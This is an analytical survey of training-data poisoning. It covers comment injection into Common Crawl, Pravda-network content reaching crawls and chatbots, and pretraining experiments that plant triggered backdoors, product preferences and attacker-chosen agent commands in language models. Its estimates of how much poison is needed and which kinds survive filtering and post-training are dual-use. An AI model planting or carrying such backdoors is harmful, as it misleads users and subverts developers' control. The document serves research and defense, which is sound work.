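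Wikimedia has since changed how it makes its snapshots, but the reason it gives is reliability. Its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a new system that draws on a central store of page content and history, intended to guarantee a certain level of service and allow the old export to be switched off. By August 2026, Wikimedia's download page marked the old article dumps as deprecated and directed users to the new files. Wikimedia now makes dumps once a month instead of on the 1st and the 20th.

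The 6.5% estimate therefore applies to a system that Wikimedia is retiring. Finding out whether an attacker can predict when the new system records a given article would require a new measurement. If the new files preserve whatever was on the page at a known moment, frontrunning would still be possible, and perhaps easier.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also put text on pages that belong to someone else, for instance in the comments under a blog post. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely such a comment is to reach a training corpus. They did this by multiplying three probabilities:

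$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after the crawler saves the page and the extraction software converts it to plain text. The last factor is the chance that the page then passes the curator's filters.

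To estimate the first factor, the team looked for comment software on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped planted comments into saved pages and ran the pages through Resiliparse. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters, which 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. The result is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

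or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, without explaining the difference.) For a million crawled pages, the estimate works out as follows.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
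| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The planted text was not the main obstacle, since even pages with their original comments passed the filters only 7.2% of the time.

In other researchers' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who picked crawled pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get that many documents into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post comments on only 6,000 to 7,000 of them.

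In other ways the estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances. It treats every page with comments as open to strangers, but in the paper's breakdown by platform only about 23% of such pages accept a comment without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they passed the later steps at the same rate, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts needed would rise to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't see spam protection that runs on a site's server. The formula also leaves out timing. CCBot has to return after the attacker posts the comment and before the site's owner deletes it, and a page in one crawl may not be in the next.

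The team did not test any of this on live sites, to avoid harming anyone. They tested posting on WordPress sites set up on their own computers, and the comments appeared in both the page's HTML and the extracted text. The estimate applies to only one pipeline, and companies with their own crawlers and filters could keep far more of these comments or almost none.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the Dolma 3 pool. The comparison gives a sense of how much of the web is open to strangers, but an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to reach that full 0.13%. The 0.13% also counts whole documents. An attacker who owns a page can write all of it, but a planted comment, which averaged 37.5 words in these tests, would usually be a small part of the page.

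An attacker can buy advertising space on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text ads among more than a million ad units on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% of the units were empty placeholders. Most online ads aren't part of the page that a server sends. The page contains an empty slot and a script that the visitor's browser runs to fetch the ad. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, doesn't run scripts, so it saves the empty slot.

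The team revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that works like a browser and therefore loads the ads. About three quarters of the ad units were in separate frames, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but it was topic links generated by Google and stray code, not text written by an advertiser. The test left out sponsored articles and other ads that a publisher approves and places itself. Those can reach the saved page as ordinary text, although an attacker would have to get each publisher to accept them.

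Defenses can also be grouped by which factor in the formula they lower. Site owners can lower the first by requiring an account, limiting how fast people can post and moderating what they write. WordPress was on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could affect a large part of the web. Curators can lower the second factor by removing comments before they extract the text. This is the surest method, but it would also remove useful answers from forums and help pages, where comments are often the main content. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately instead. Dolma 3's current filters score each document as a whole, so a bad comment can pass if the article it appears under is good.

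They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating new comments as a higher risk. Honest readers add comments all the time, so a new comment alone is weak evidence of poisoning. The comparison would be more useful if it were used to find similar claims that appear on many unrelated pages within a few weeks, because a large campaign would have to produce that pattern.

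Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes certain kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on about 250 to 300 poisoned documents of each kind. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the rewritten documents and a nonsense trigger word in 6.7%, but plain claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting may therefore protect a model from backdoors that need an exact trigger, while leaving most ordinary-sounding falsehoods in place.

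### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Outsiders can publish text in bulk without access to anyone else's site. The Pravda network, for example, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 websites, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots more than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming."

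The best evidence that the pages reach Common Crawl is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research lab at the American think tank the Atlantic Council. The archive had 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, which make the pages easy for crawlers to find. It also thinks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, had probably begun to treat the domain as more valuable. The site was growing even faster than its presence in the archive, and Common Crawl was missing most of the new material.

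Even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl of two billion, they would be one page in 50,000. DFRLab still concludes that they will "almost certainly skew" future models' output on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is possible, since few other pages may cover some of those subjects, but the audit doesn't demonstrate it. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages, because its test model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and most of the pages are newer.

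It did test older material from other sources. The method was to give the model the opening of an article and see whether it continued with the original text. The results varied:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged American biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
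| Articles on sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages, because scripts load the text | Not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a Glassbridge site | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The Glassbridge articles failed, like the advertisements, because CCBot doesn't run scripts. Thousands of Doppelgänger pages did get into the archive, but DFRLab found no trace of them in the model. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing the wording. Llama did reproduce RT text, but it could have learned that text from a copy that never passed through Common Crawl, since other sites often copy news articles and press releases. A model that recites an article when given its first sentence also won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks an ordinary question.

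*The Digital Poisoners*, by Brandizzi, reports a much larger count. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the network and found nearly 2 million matching documents for 2024 alone. This figure is probably far too high. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages and is part of the name of long-established newspapers, including a Slovak daily and Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian news site critical of the Kremlin. Ukrainian and Slovak documents make up two thirds of his matches, and the count begins in 2013, well before the English-language site that DFRLab examined. Brandizzi classifies only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda, and he did not analyze the English ones.

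The same problem affects his finding about Nemotron, a curated dataset from Nvidia. He found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality portion and 2 per million in its low-quality portion, and suggests that filters may miss subtle propaganda. But if many of the matches come from real newspapers, a working quality filter would produce the same pattern.

### Training data and live search

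A web page can affect a chatbot's answer in two ways, which reports about Pravda and chatbots often conflate. The model may have trained on the page, which then influenced its parameters. Or the chatbot may find and read the page while searching the web to answer a question, even if the model never trained on it. DFRLab notes that a search service can block a bad site immediately, whereas removing something a model has already learned is much harder.

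In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza covered the report in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The title refers to training data, but in the passage Meduza quotes, NewsGuard accuses the network of infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data," which refers to live search.

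Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, all of which could search the web. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, and only four of those used the links to support a false claim.

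Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that poor sources dominate the search results. All 34 citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and none from questions about widely debunked claims. They argue that successful grooming would have shown up across all kinds of questions. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

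Their study is small, as they acknowledge. Asking 13 questions 32 times each gives a good idea of how consistent the chatbots are, but not of how they would handle other questions. Some citations were also less harmless than the low totals suggest. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a claim, about a third presented its sites as one side of conflicting reports, and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

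The argument against grooming is weaker than the measurements, because a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to pick subjects that nobody else covers, and the citations would then appear in the same pattern that the team found. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such data voids for this purpose. Lawfare likewise attributes some chatbot failures to laundered stories that appear in search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. The gap in coverage explains why the tactic works, but does not rule out that someone exploited it on purpose.

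Common Crawl had only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, and both NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues had finished their tests by the following April, so training on those pages can hardly explain the answers. The companies could have collected more pages through their own crawlers, and the network also publishes in other languages, but live search is the simpler explanation, especially for answers that linked to the sites. Neither test can show how training on the 40,000 pages archived by late 2025 would affect a model's answers.

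A newspaper that blocks CCBot keeps its articles, including corrections of false stories, out of future crawls, which can leave gaps in training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking by news sites may skew training sets toward low-quality or polarized content.

Curators can remove known Pravda domains before training, and comparing crawls could help them find new ones, since few legitimate sites grow from 37 archived pages to 40,000 in a year. The network mostly republishes other people's material, so removing its domains reduces the number of copies but leaves the originals in the crawl, along with any copies on sites that nobody has yet connected to the network.

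## What planted documents do to a language model

To see whether planted text changes a finished model, researchers poison a dataset, pretrain a model on it and compare the result with a model trained on clean data. They add the poison after curation, so these experiments leave out the crawler and the filters. Each combination of poison rate and model size needs its own expensive pretraining run, so the models are small by commercial standards. The largest model pretrained for the experiments described here has 13 billion parameters.

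### Four attacks at the same poison rate

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. The planted documents were chats between a user and an assistant, laid out in the formats of five existing chatbots. The team later used a different format for its own models, since an attacker would not know which format they would use.

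The team then put every model through two stages of clean post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on example conversations with good answers. In direct preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to favor the better one.

| Attack | What the planted chats taught | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
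| Prompt theft | Repeat the whole prompt after a trigger | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a handwritten attack got from clean models |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Always favor one product, or one false fact, with no trigger | A consistent shift toward the planted answers |

To decide what counts as gibberish, the team used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

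$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the judging model gave the typical token a probability of about 1%. The team treated any output with a perplexity over 100 as gibberish. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced gibberish as rarely as clean ones.

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. The team planted 50 product preferences and 50 factual errors, such as the claim that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant, and tested the models on questions they had not seen. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. This test can detect small shifts in probability, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot would give the false answer in conversation.

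The jailbreaking backdoor still had some effect. When the prompt contained the trigger, poisoned models often became incoherent, though no more harmful by the team's measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a behavior as complex as answering unsafe requests coherently. If so, a more capable model might keep this backdoor.

Of the four attacks, the team tested only denial of service at lower poisoning rates. It clearly survived post-training at every model size, even when only 0.001% of tokens, or one million tokens, were poisoned.

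Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the Dolma data used for an earlier OLMo model and an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the whole dataset. That estimate again assumes a malicious edit to every article, and it depends on an older data mix. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the Dolma 3 mix, so the same calculation gives 0.0026%, far below the 0.1% at which three of the four attacks worked.

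### A fixed number of documents

Every model in that experiment trained on the same amount of text, so a rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. The results therefore can't show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain amount of poison. The difference matters a great deal for large models. If a backdoor requires a share $r$ of the training tokens, an attacker who writes documents of $L$ tokens each needs

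$$N = \frac{rD}{L}$$

documents to poison a dataset of $D$ tokens, and $N$ grows in step with the dataset. If the backdoor requires a fixed number of documents instead, a bigger dataset costs the attacker nothing extra.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by giving larger models more data. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. The table compares the number of documents an attacker would need at a fixed rate of 0.1% with the share of tokens that 250 documents represent, using the paper's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

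| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then a few hundred random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for 72 models in all.

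The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text visibly broken. The backdoor also tended to appear at a similar point in training for every model, after it had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

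The two denial-of-service experiments agree reasonably well if we convert their figures to tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, a clear effect began somewhere between 100,000 and a million.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed training from a halfway checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5% of training samples, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples. They found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success, whether the dataset had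 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment were long and mostly poison. Graf and colleagues use that number to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to comment on, but each document was about 34 times as long as a 50-token comment. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need 8,400 comments to match the 250 documents. Neither team tested whether short comments can plant the same backdoor.

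### Text that favors one company

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text could make a model prefer one company over a rival, since a company would have more use for chatbots that recommend its products than for ones that produce gibberish. They used short questions and answers of the kind someone might leave in a comment section. Each run favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The team wrote 60 question-and-answer pairs for each comparison, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

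The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were pretrained on web text from Dolma 3, with about 40 tokens per parameter. A model's score was the share of test items on which it gave a higher probability to the answer favoring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. Post-training was supervised fine-tuning on clean data.

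The next table gives the rise in this score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. The share left is the rise after post-training divided by the rise before post-training.

| Model size | Rise at 0.001% of tokens, before and after | Share left | Rise at 0.1% of tokens, before and after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0, then 1.8 | 60% | 18.6, then 7.4 | 40% |
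| 150 million | 4.7, then 3.1 | 66% | 20.1, then 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5, then 4.2 | 65% | 19.6, then 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1, then 1.5 | 14% | 20.7, then 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2, then 2.3 | 21% | 19.0, then 2.6 | 14% |

At both poisoning rates, post-training removed a larger share of the effect in the two largest models than in the three smaller ones. At 0.1%, the share left drops from 40% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. At 0.001%, the number of points left does not fall steadily with model size, because the larger models started from a bigger effect. That effect was bigger partly because they were trained on more poisoned tokens. At a fixed rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model received twenty times as many as the 65-million-parameter one.

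The numbers after post-training are also small, so chance may explain some of the differences. Each score is based on 20 test items for each of three contests, and the results have no error bars. They do not establish that a model with 709 million parameters resists poisoning better than one with 1.3 billion.

The format of the poison made little difference before post-training. The team tested text labeled as a chat, text labeled as question and answer, and unlabeled plain text, each at 0.1%. In the largest model, plain text raised the score by 18.2 points before post-training, but afterward the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's. At this size, the effect of plain text lasted least well of the three, though plain text would be the hardest to filter out.

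### Half a million poisoned tokens

At first sight these results are hard to square with the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model ten times as large. A worked example helps. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the lowest poison rate

$$1.3 \times 10^9 \times 40 = 52 \text{ billion tokens}, \qquad 0.001\% \times 52 \text{ billion} = 520{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

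At 50 tokens each, that is roughly 10,000 insertions. Since each run used only 40 different texts, each one must have appeared about 260 times during training.

The planted preference used 10,000 insertions, a rate of 0.001%, while the gibberish backdoor used 250 documents. Measured in tokens, the two attacks were almost the same size, at 520,000 for the preference and 420,000 for the gibberish. Yet the gibberish backdoor took over the model's output whenever the trigger appeared, while the planted preference moved a score by 11.2 points and mostly faded after post-training.

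A likely explanation is competition from ordinary text. A rare trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so every example the model sees of it points the same way. Boeing and Airbus appear in a great many honest documents, which keep pulling the model back toward whatever the rest of the web says about them. As a crude illustration, suppose a model learns an answer in proportion to how often the text supports it. If an attacker plants $k$ passages, and each billion tokens of clean text contains $m$ passages that point the other way, the planted share in $D$ billion tokens is

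$$\frac{k}{k + mD}$$

For a rare trigger, $m$ is zero and the share is 1, however large the dataset gets. For a preference, the share shrinks as clean text is added. With 10,000 planted passages and an invented value of $m = 1{,}000$, the share would be 16% in 52 billion tokens and about 2% in 520 billion.

None of the three teams tested this interpretation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Graf and colleagues' smallest model was trained on 2.6 billion tokens, about 260,000 (0.01%) of them poisoned, and shifted by 9.5 points. Their 709-million-parameter model was trained on 28 billion tokens, about 284,000 (0.001%) of them poisoned, and shifted by 11.1 points. Ten times as much clean text did not dilute the effect, perhaps because larger models learn more from each example. But a similar comparison did show dilution. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points after training on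 6 billion tokens with 600,000 poisoned, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11.2 points after training on 52 billion with 520,000 poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation also fits this explanation poorly. It survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even for facts that the web states correctly many times. They planted a lot of poison but apparently spread it over 100 comparisons, which would be about a million tokens for each. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 52 million poisoned tokens about a single pair of companies at the 0.1% rate and kept only 2.6 points. The two teams used different post-training data and different amounts of pretraining text per parameter, and neither isolated the cause. An experiment with two invented companies, which no unpoisoned page could mention, would test the competition explanation directly.

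### Poison that never shows the planted answer

In all of these attacks, someone searching the training data for the unwanted behavior could find examples of it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can also learn an answer that appears nowhere in its training data. They call this indirect poisoning, and they used it to let dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained on their data.

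The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. A search then produces other texts that adjust a model's parameters during training in nearly the same direction as the secret pair would. The owner adds only these texts to the dataset. After training, the owner gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among its 20 most probable predictions. A model not trained on the dataset would rank any given random token that high about 0.04% of the time.

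The team pretrained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned. The largest model predicted the secret so well that the probability of doing at least as well by chance was about $10^{-55}$. This is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something from the poison, though a token among its top 20 predictions isn't necessarily one it would write.

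For now, the method would be hard for an attacker to use. The attacker must know the target model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens, and have enough computing power to pretrain a similar model. The method also produces strings of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated them all low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. The main lesson for curators is that searching for the harmful answer itself could find nothing even if the data are poisoned.

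### What post-training removes and what it leaves

Post-training seems most effective against behavior it directly trains against. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, removed the jailbreaking backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' models even though the training examples never contained the trigger.

Souly and colleagues found something similar with their language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in which an assistant answered German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The test favored the defender, because the examples directly opposed the planted behavior, which a developer would not normally know. But every chatbot developer trains against harmful answers anyway, so the result is a reasonable guide to what might happen to a jailbreak.

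Ordinary training does less to remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain Pythia on clean text, the backdoor weakened only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived both stages of post-training, although every example in those stages showed a coherent answer. Post-training therefore doesn't always overwrite behavior that its examples contradict. The examples may have to come close to the planted situation, as refusals do for harmful requests.

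Later work found a more serious backdoor that survives further training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, it survived supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

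The team counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. For the largest model, this happened on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string placed in unrelated material. The command almost never appeared on prompts without a trigger. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the 10.5% figure would correspond to only about 0.35% per attempt, which is still worrying for an agent that runs thousands of tasks.

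The ordinary text also worked much better than the rare trigger, which casts some doubt on the idea that rare triggers are the easiest to plant. But the two triggers appeared in different places in the prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

The backdoor had little effect right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of the requests it would later receive. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning, even though that stage used only clean data. Testing the model straight after pretraining would therefore have missed much of the backdoor's effect.

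With the more successful trigger, the rate after all post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so the larger ones did not see more of it. Souly and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors lasted better in larger models, though that team planted them by fine-tuning. Post-training may affect a preference between companies differently from a triggered command. In any case, Graf and colleagues' results do not establish that larger models generally lose more of their poison.

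Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not persist, and they never put the gibberish backdoor through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues nonetheless describe the backdoors in that work as surviving post-training. The best evidence that a gibberish backdoor lasts comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used more poison and smaller models than Souly and colleagues did.

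### From these experiments to commercial models

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets offer more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same. Their measurements support this for datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The Dolma 3 mix has almost 6 trillion tokens, so 250 documents would make up a share of it about 23 times smaller than the smallest share the team tested. The pattern may well continue at that size, but none of these experiments used a dataset that large.

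The training would differ too. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for only about 5% of the usual OLMo pretraining run. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that focuses on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on planted behavior is unknown. Commercial post-training is also likely to be longer and more varied than in these studies, which could remove more of the poison or, as happened with the agents, cause a hidden behavior to appear.

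The amount of poison needed probably also depends on the behavior, and gibberish is about the simplest one to teach a model. Hu and colleagues' strong results required around half a million poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave a lower figure, 0.8%, so neither is precise.

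Curation would remove some of the most effective poison before it reached a model. Random characters can plant a backdoor with very few documents, but they are the kind of poison that filters and automatic rewriting remove best. Claims about companies are much more likely to get through, but their effect had mostly worn off after post-training in Graf and colleagues' largest models. Hu and colleagues' poison may avoid both problems because it reads as ordinary prose and its effect lasts, but an attacker would have to get an enormous number of documents into the corpus to match their main results.

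Outsiders cannot afford to repeat these experiments at commercial scale, but the companies that train the largest models could run similar ones at little extra cost. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which backdoors still work at the end of training.

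## JFT-300M: Google's private collection of web images

JFT-300M is a collection of about 300 million web images that Google has used to pretrain image models. Google has released neither the images nor a list of their sources, so outsiders can't inspect the collection the way anyone can look up a web page in Common Crawl's index and read the saved copy. Nearly everything outsiders know about JFT-300M comes from papers by Google's own researchers, which are about accuracy rather than security.

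### 300 million images and an algorithm's labels

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest description of JFT-300M. The collection derives from the data behind Google's image search. Its 300 million images have 375 million labels from 18,291 categories, including 1,165 types of animal and 5,720 types of vehicle. The categories form a tree up to 12 levels deep, so a picture of an apple also counts as a picture of fruit.

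An algorithm labeled the images using a mixture of "raw web signals," connections between web pages and user feedback. According to *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Gupta, 2017), a post on Google's research blog, this produced over a billion labels, from which another algorithm selected the 375 million it rated most reliable. About 20% of those are still wrong. For example, the algorithm could confuse a tortoise with tortoise-shell glasses. Nobody knows how many correct labels are missing, because no one has fully annotated the images.

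Basic counts for JFT-300M vary between papers. Sun and colleagues report an average of 1.26 labels per image, while *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) reports 1.89 labels per image and 305 million training images. The researchers may have counted differently or used different versions of the dataset, and outsiders can't tell which.

The categories also vary widely in size. There are more than two million pictures of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and about 2,000 categories have fewer than 20 pictures each. A hundred planted pictures would be one in every three million pictures in the collection, but if they were all labeled "train conductor," they would make up 43% of that category. As with the small Oromo corpus made from Common Crawl, poisoning a tiny fraction of the whole dataset can poison a large fraction of one part of it.

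### What more images bought

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether image models would keep improving with more data. They pretrained a model on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full collection, then adapted each version to finding objects in photographs. The results roughly followed

$$\text{score}(N) \approx a + b \log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is the number of pretraining images and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the task. Each tenfold increase in images therefore added about the same number of points.

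Pretraining on JFT-300M also beat pretraining on ImageNet, a public dataset with over a million hand-labeled photographs, scoring 36.7 rather than 34.3 on a standard object-detection test. The variety of labels mattered little. With 30 million images, a model trained on all the categories scored 31.9, and one trained only on categories shared with ImageNet scored 31.2. These results gave developers a good reason to collect more pictures and tolerate imperfect labels.

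Sun and colleagues suggest that the scale of the data can overpower errors in the labels. This is plausible for scattered errors, which pull a model in different directions, but it may not apply to poison. If an attacker's pictures all carry the same mark and the same false label, the model has a consistent pattern to learn. The poison would also be hard to notice, because a fifth of the 375 million labels are already wrong, and a few thousand planted labels would hardly stand out among those 75 million.

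### Why researchers call it unlabeled

JFT-300M counts as unlabeled because no person annotated it, but Google's researchers often trained models on its machine-made labels. Sun and colleagues did so, and *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) used the labels to train an influential set of image models.

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, ignored JFT's labels. They trained a model on ImageNet and used it to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories each JFT picture belonged to. From the predictions with confidence above 0.3, they kept the 130,000 most confident in each category, and repeated some pictures in categories that had too few. This gave 130 million training images, 81 million of them unique, and left nearly three quarters of the collection unused. They then trained a larger model on ImageNet and these pictures together,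 and repeated the process using the new model to label the pictures. The final model reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 percentage points above the previous best.

This is not strictly self-supervised learning, because the guesses depend on ImageNet's human labels. But an attacker could not have affected this model by manipulating the web signals behind Google's labels. A planted picture could still have got through if the ImageNet model recognized it confidently. For example, a photograph of a dog with a small mark in one corner is usually still easy to recognize as a dog.

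### Successors, and the images behind current models

Google went on to build much larger collections, and the newest of them replaced category labels with text from the web.

| Collection | Images | Labels or text |
|---|---|---|
| JFT-300M | 300 million | Machine-made labels in 18,291 categories |
| JFT-3B | Nearly 3 billion | Semi-automatic labels in about 30,000 categories |
| Extended JFT | About 4 billion | Semi-automatic labels in about 30,000 categories |
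| WebLI | About 10 billion | Web text in 109 languages, plus text that software read from the images |

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) used JFT-3B in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. Human raters checked some of the dataset's labels and helped remove offensive pictures. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a model trained on the extended version. JFT-300M also remained in use, for instance in the experiments of *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* (2023).

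*PaLI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced WebLI, a dataset of web images and text that Google collected in 2021 and 2022. The text includes alt-text, the description that a site owner attaches to a picture for people who can't see it. Whoever puts a picture online can therefore supply both the image and the words that a model learns to connect with it. To train PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, Chen and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 10% of WebLI's image-text pairs, about one billion.

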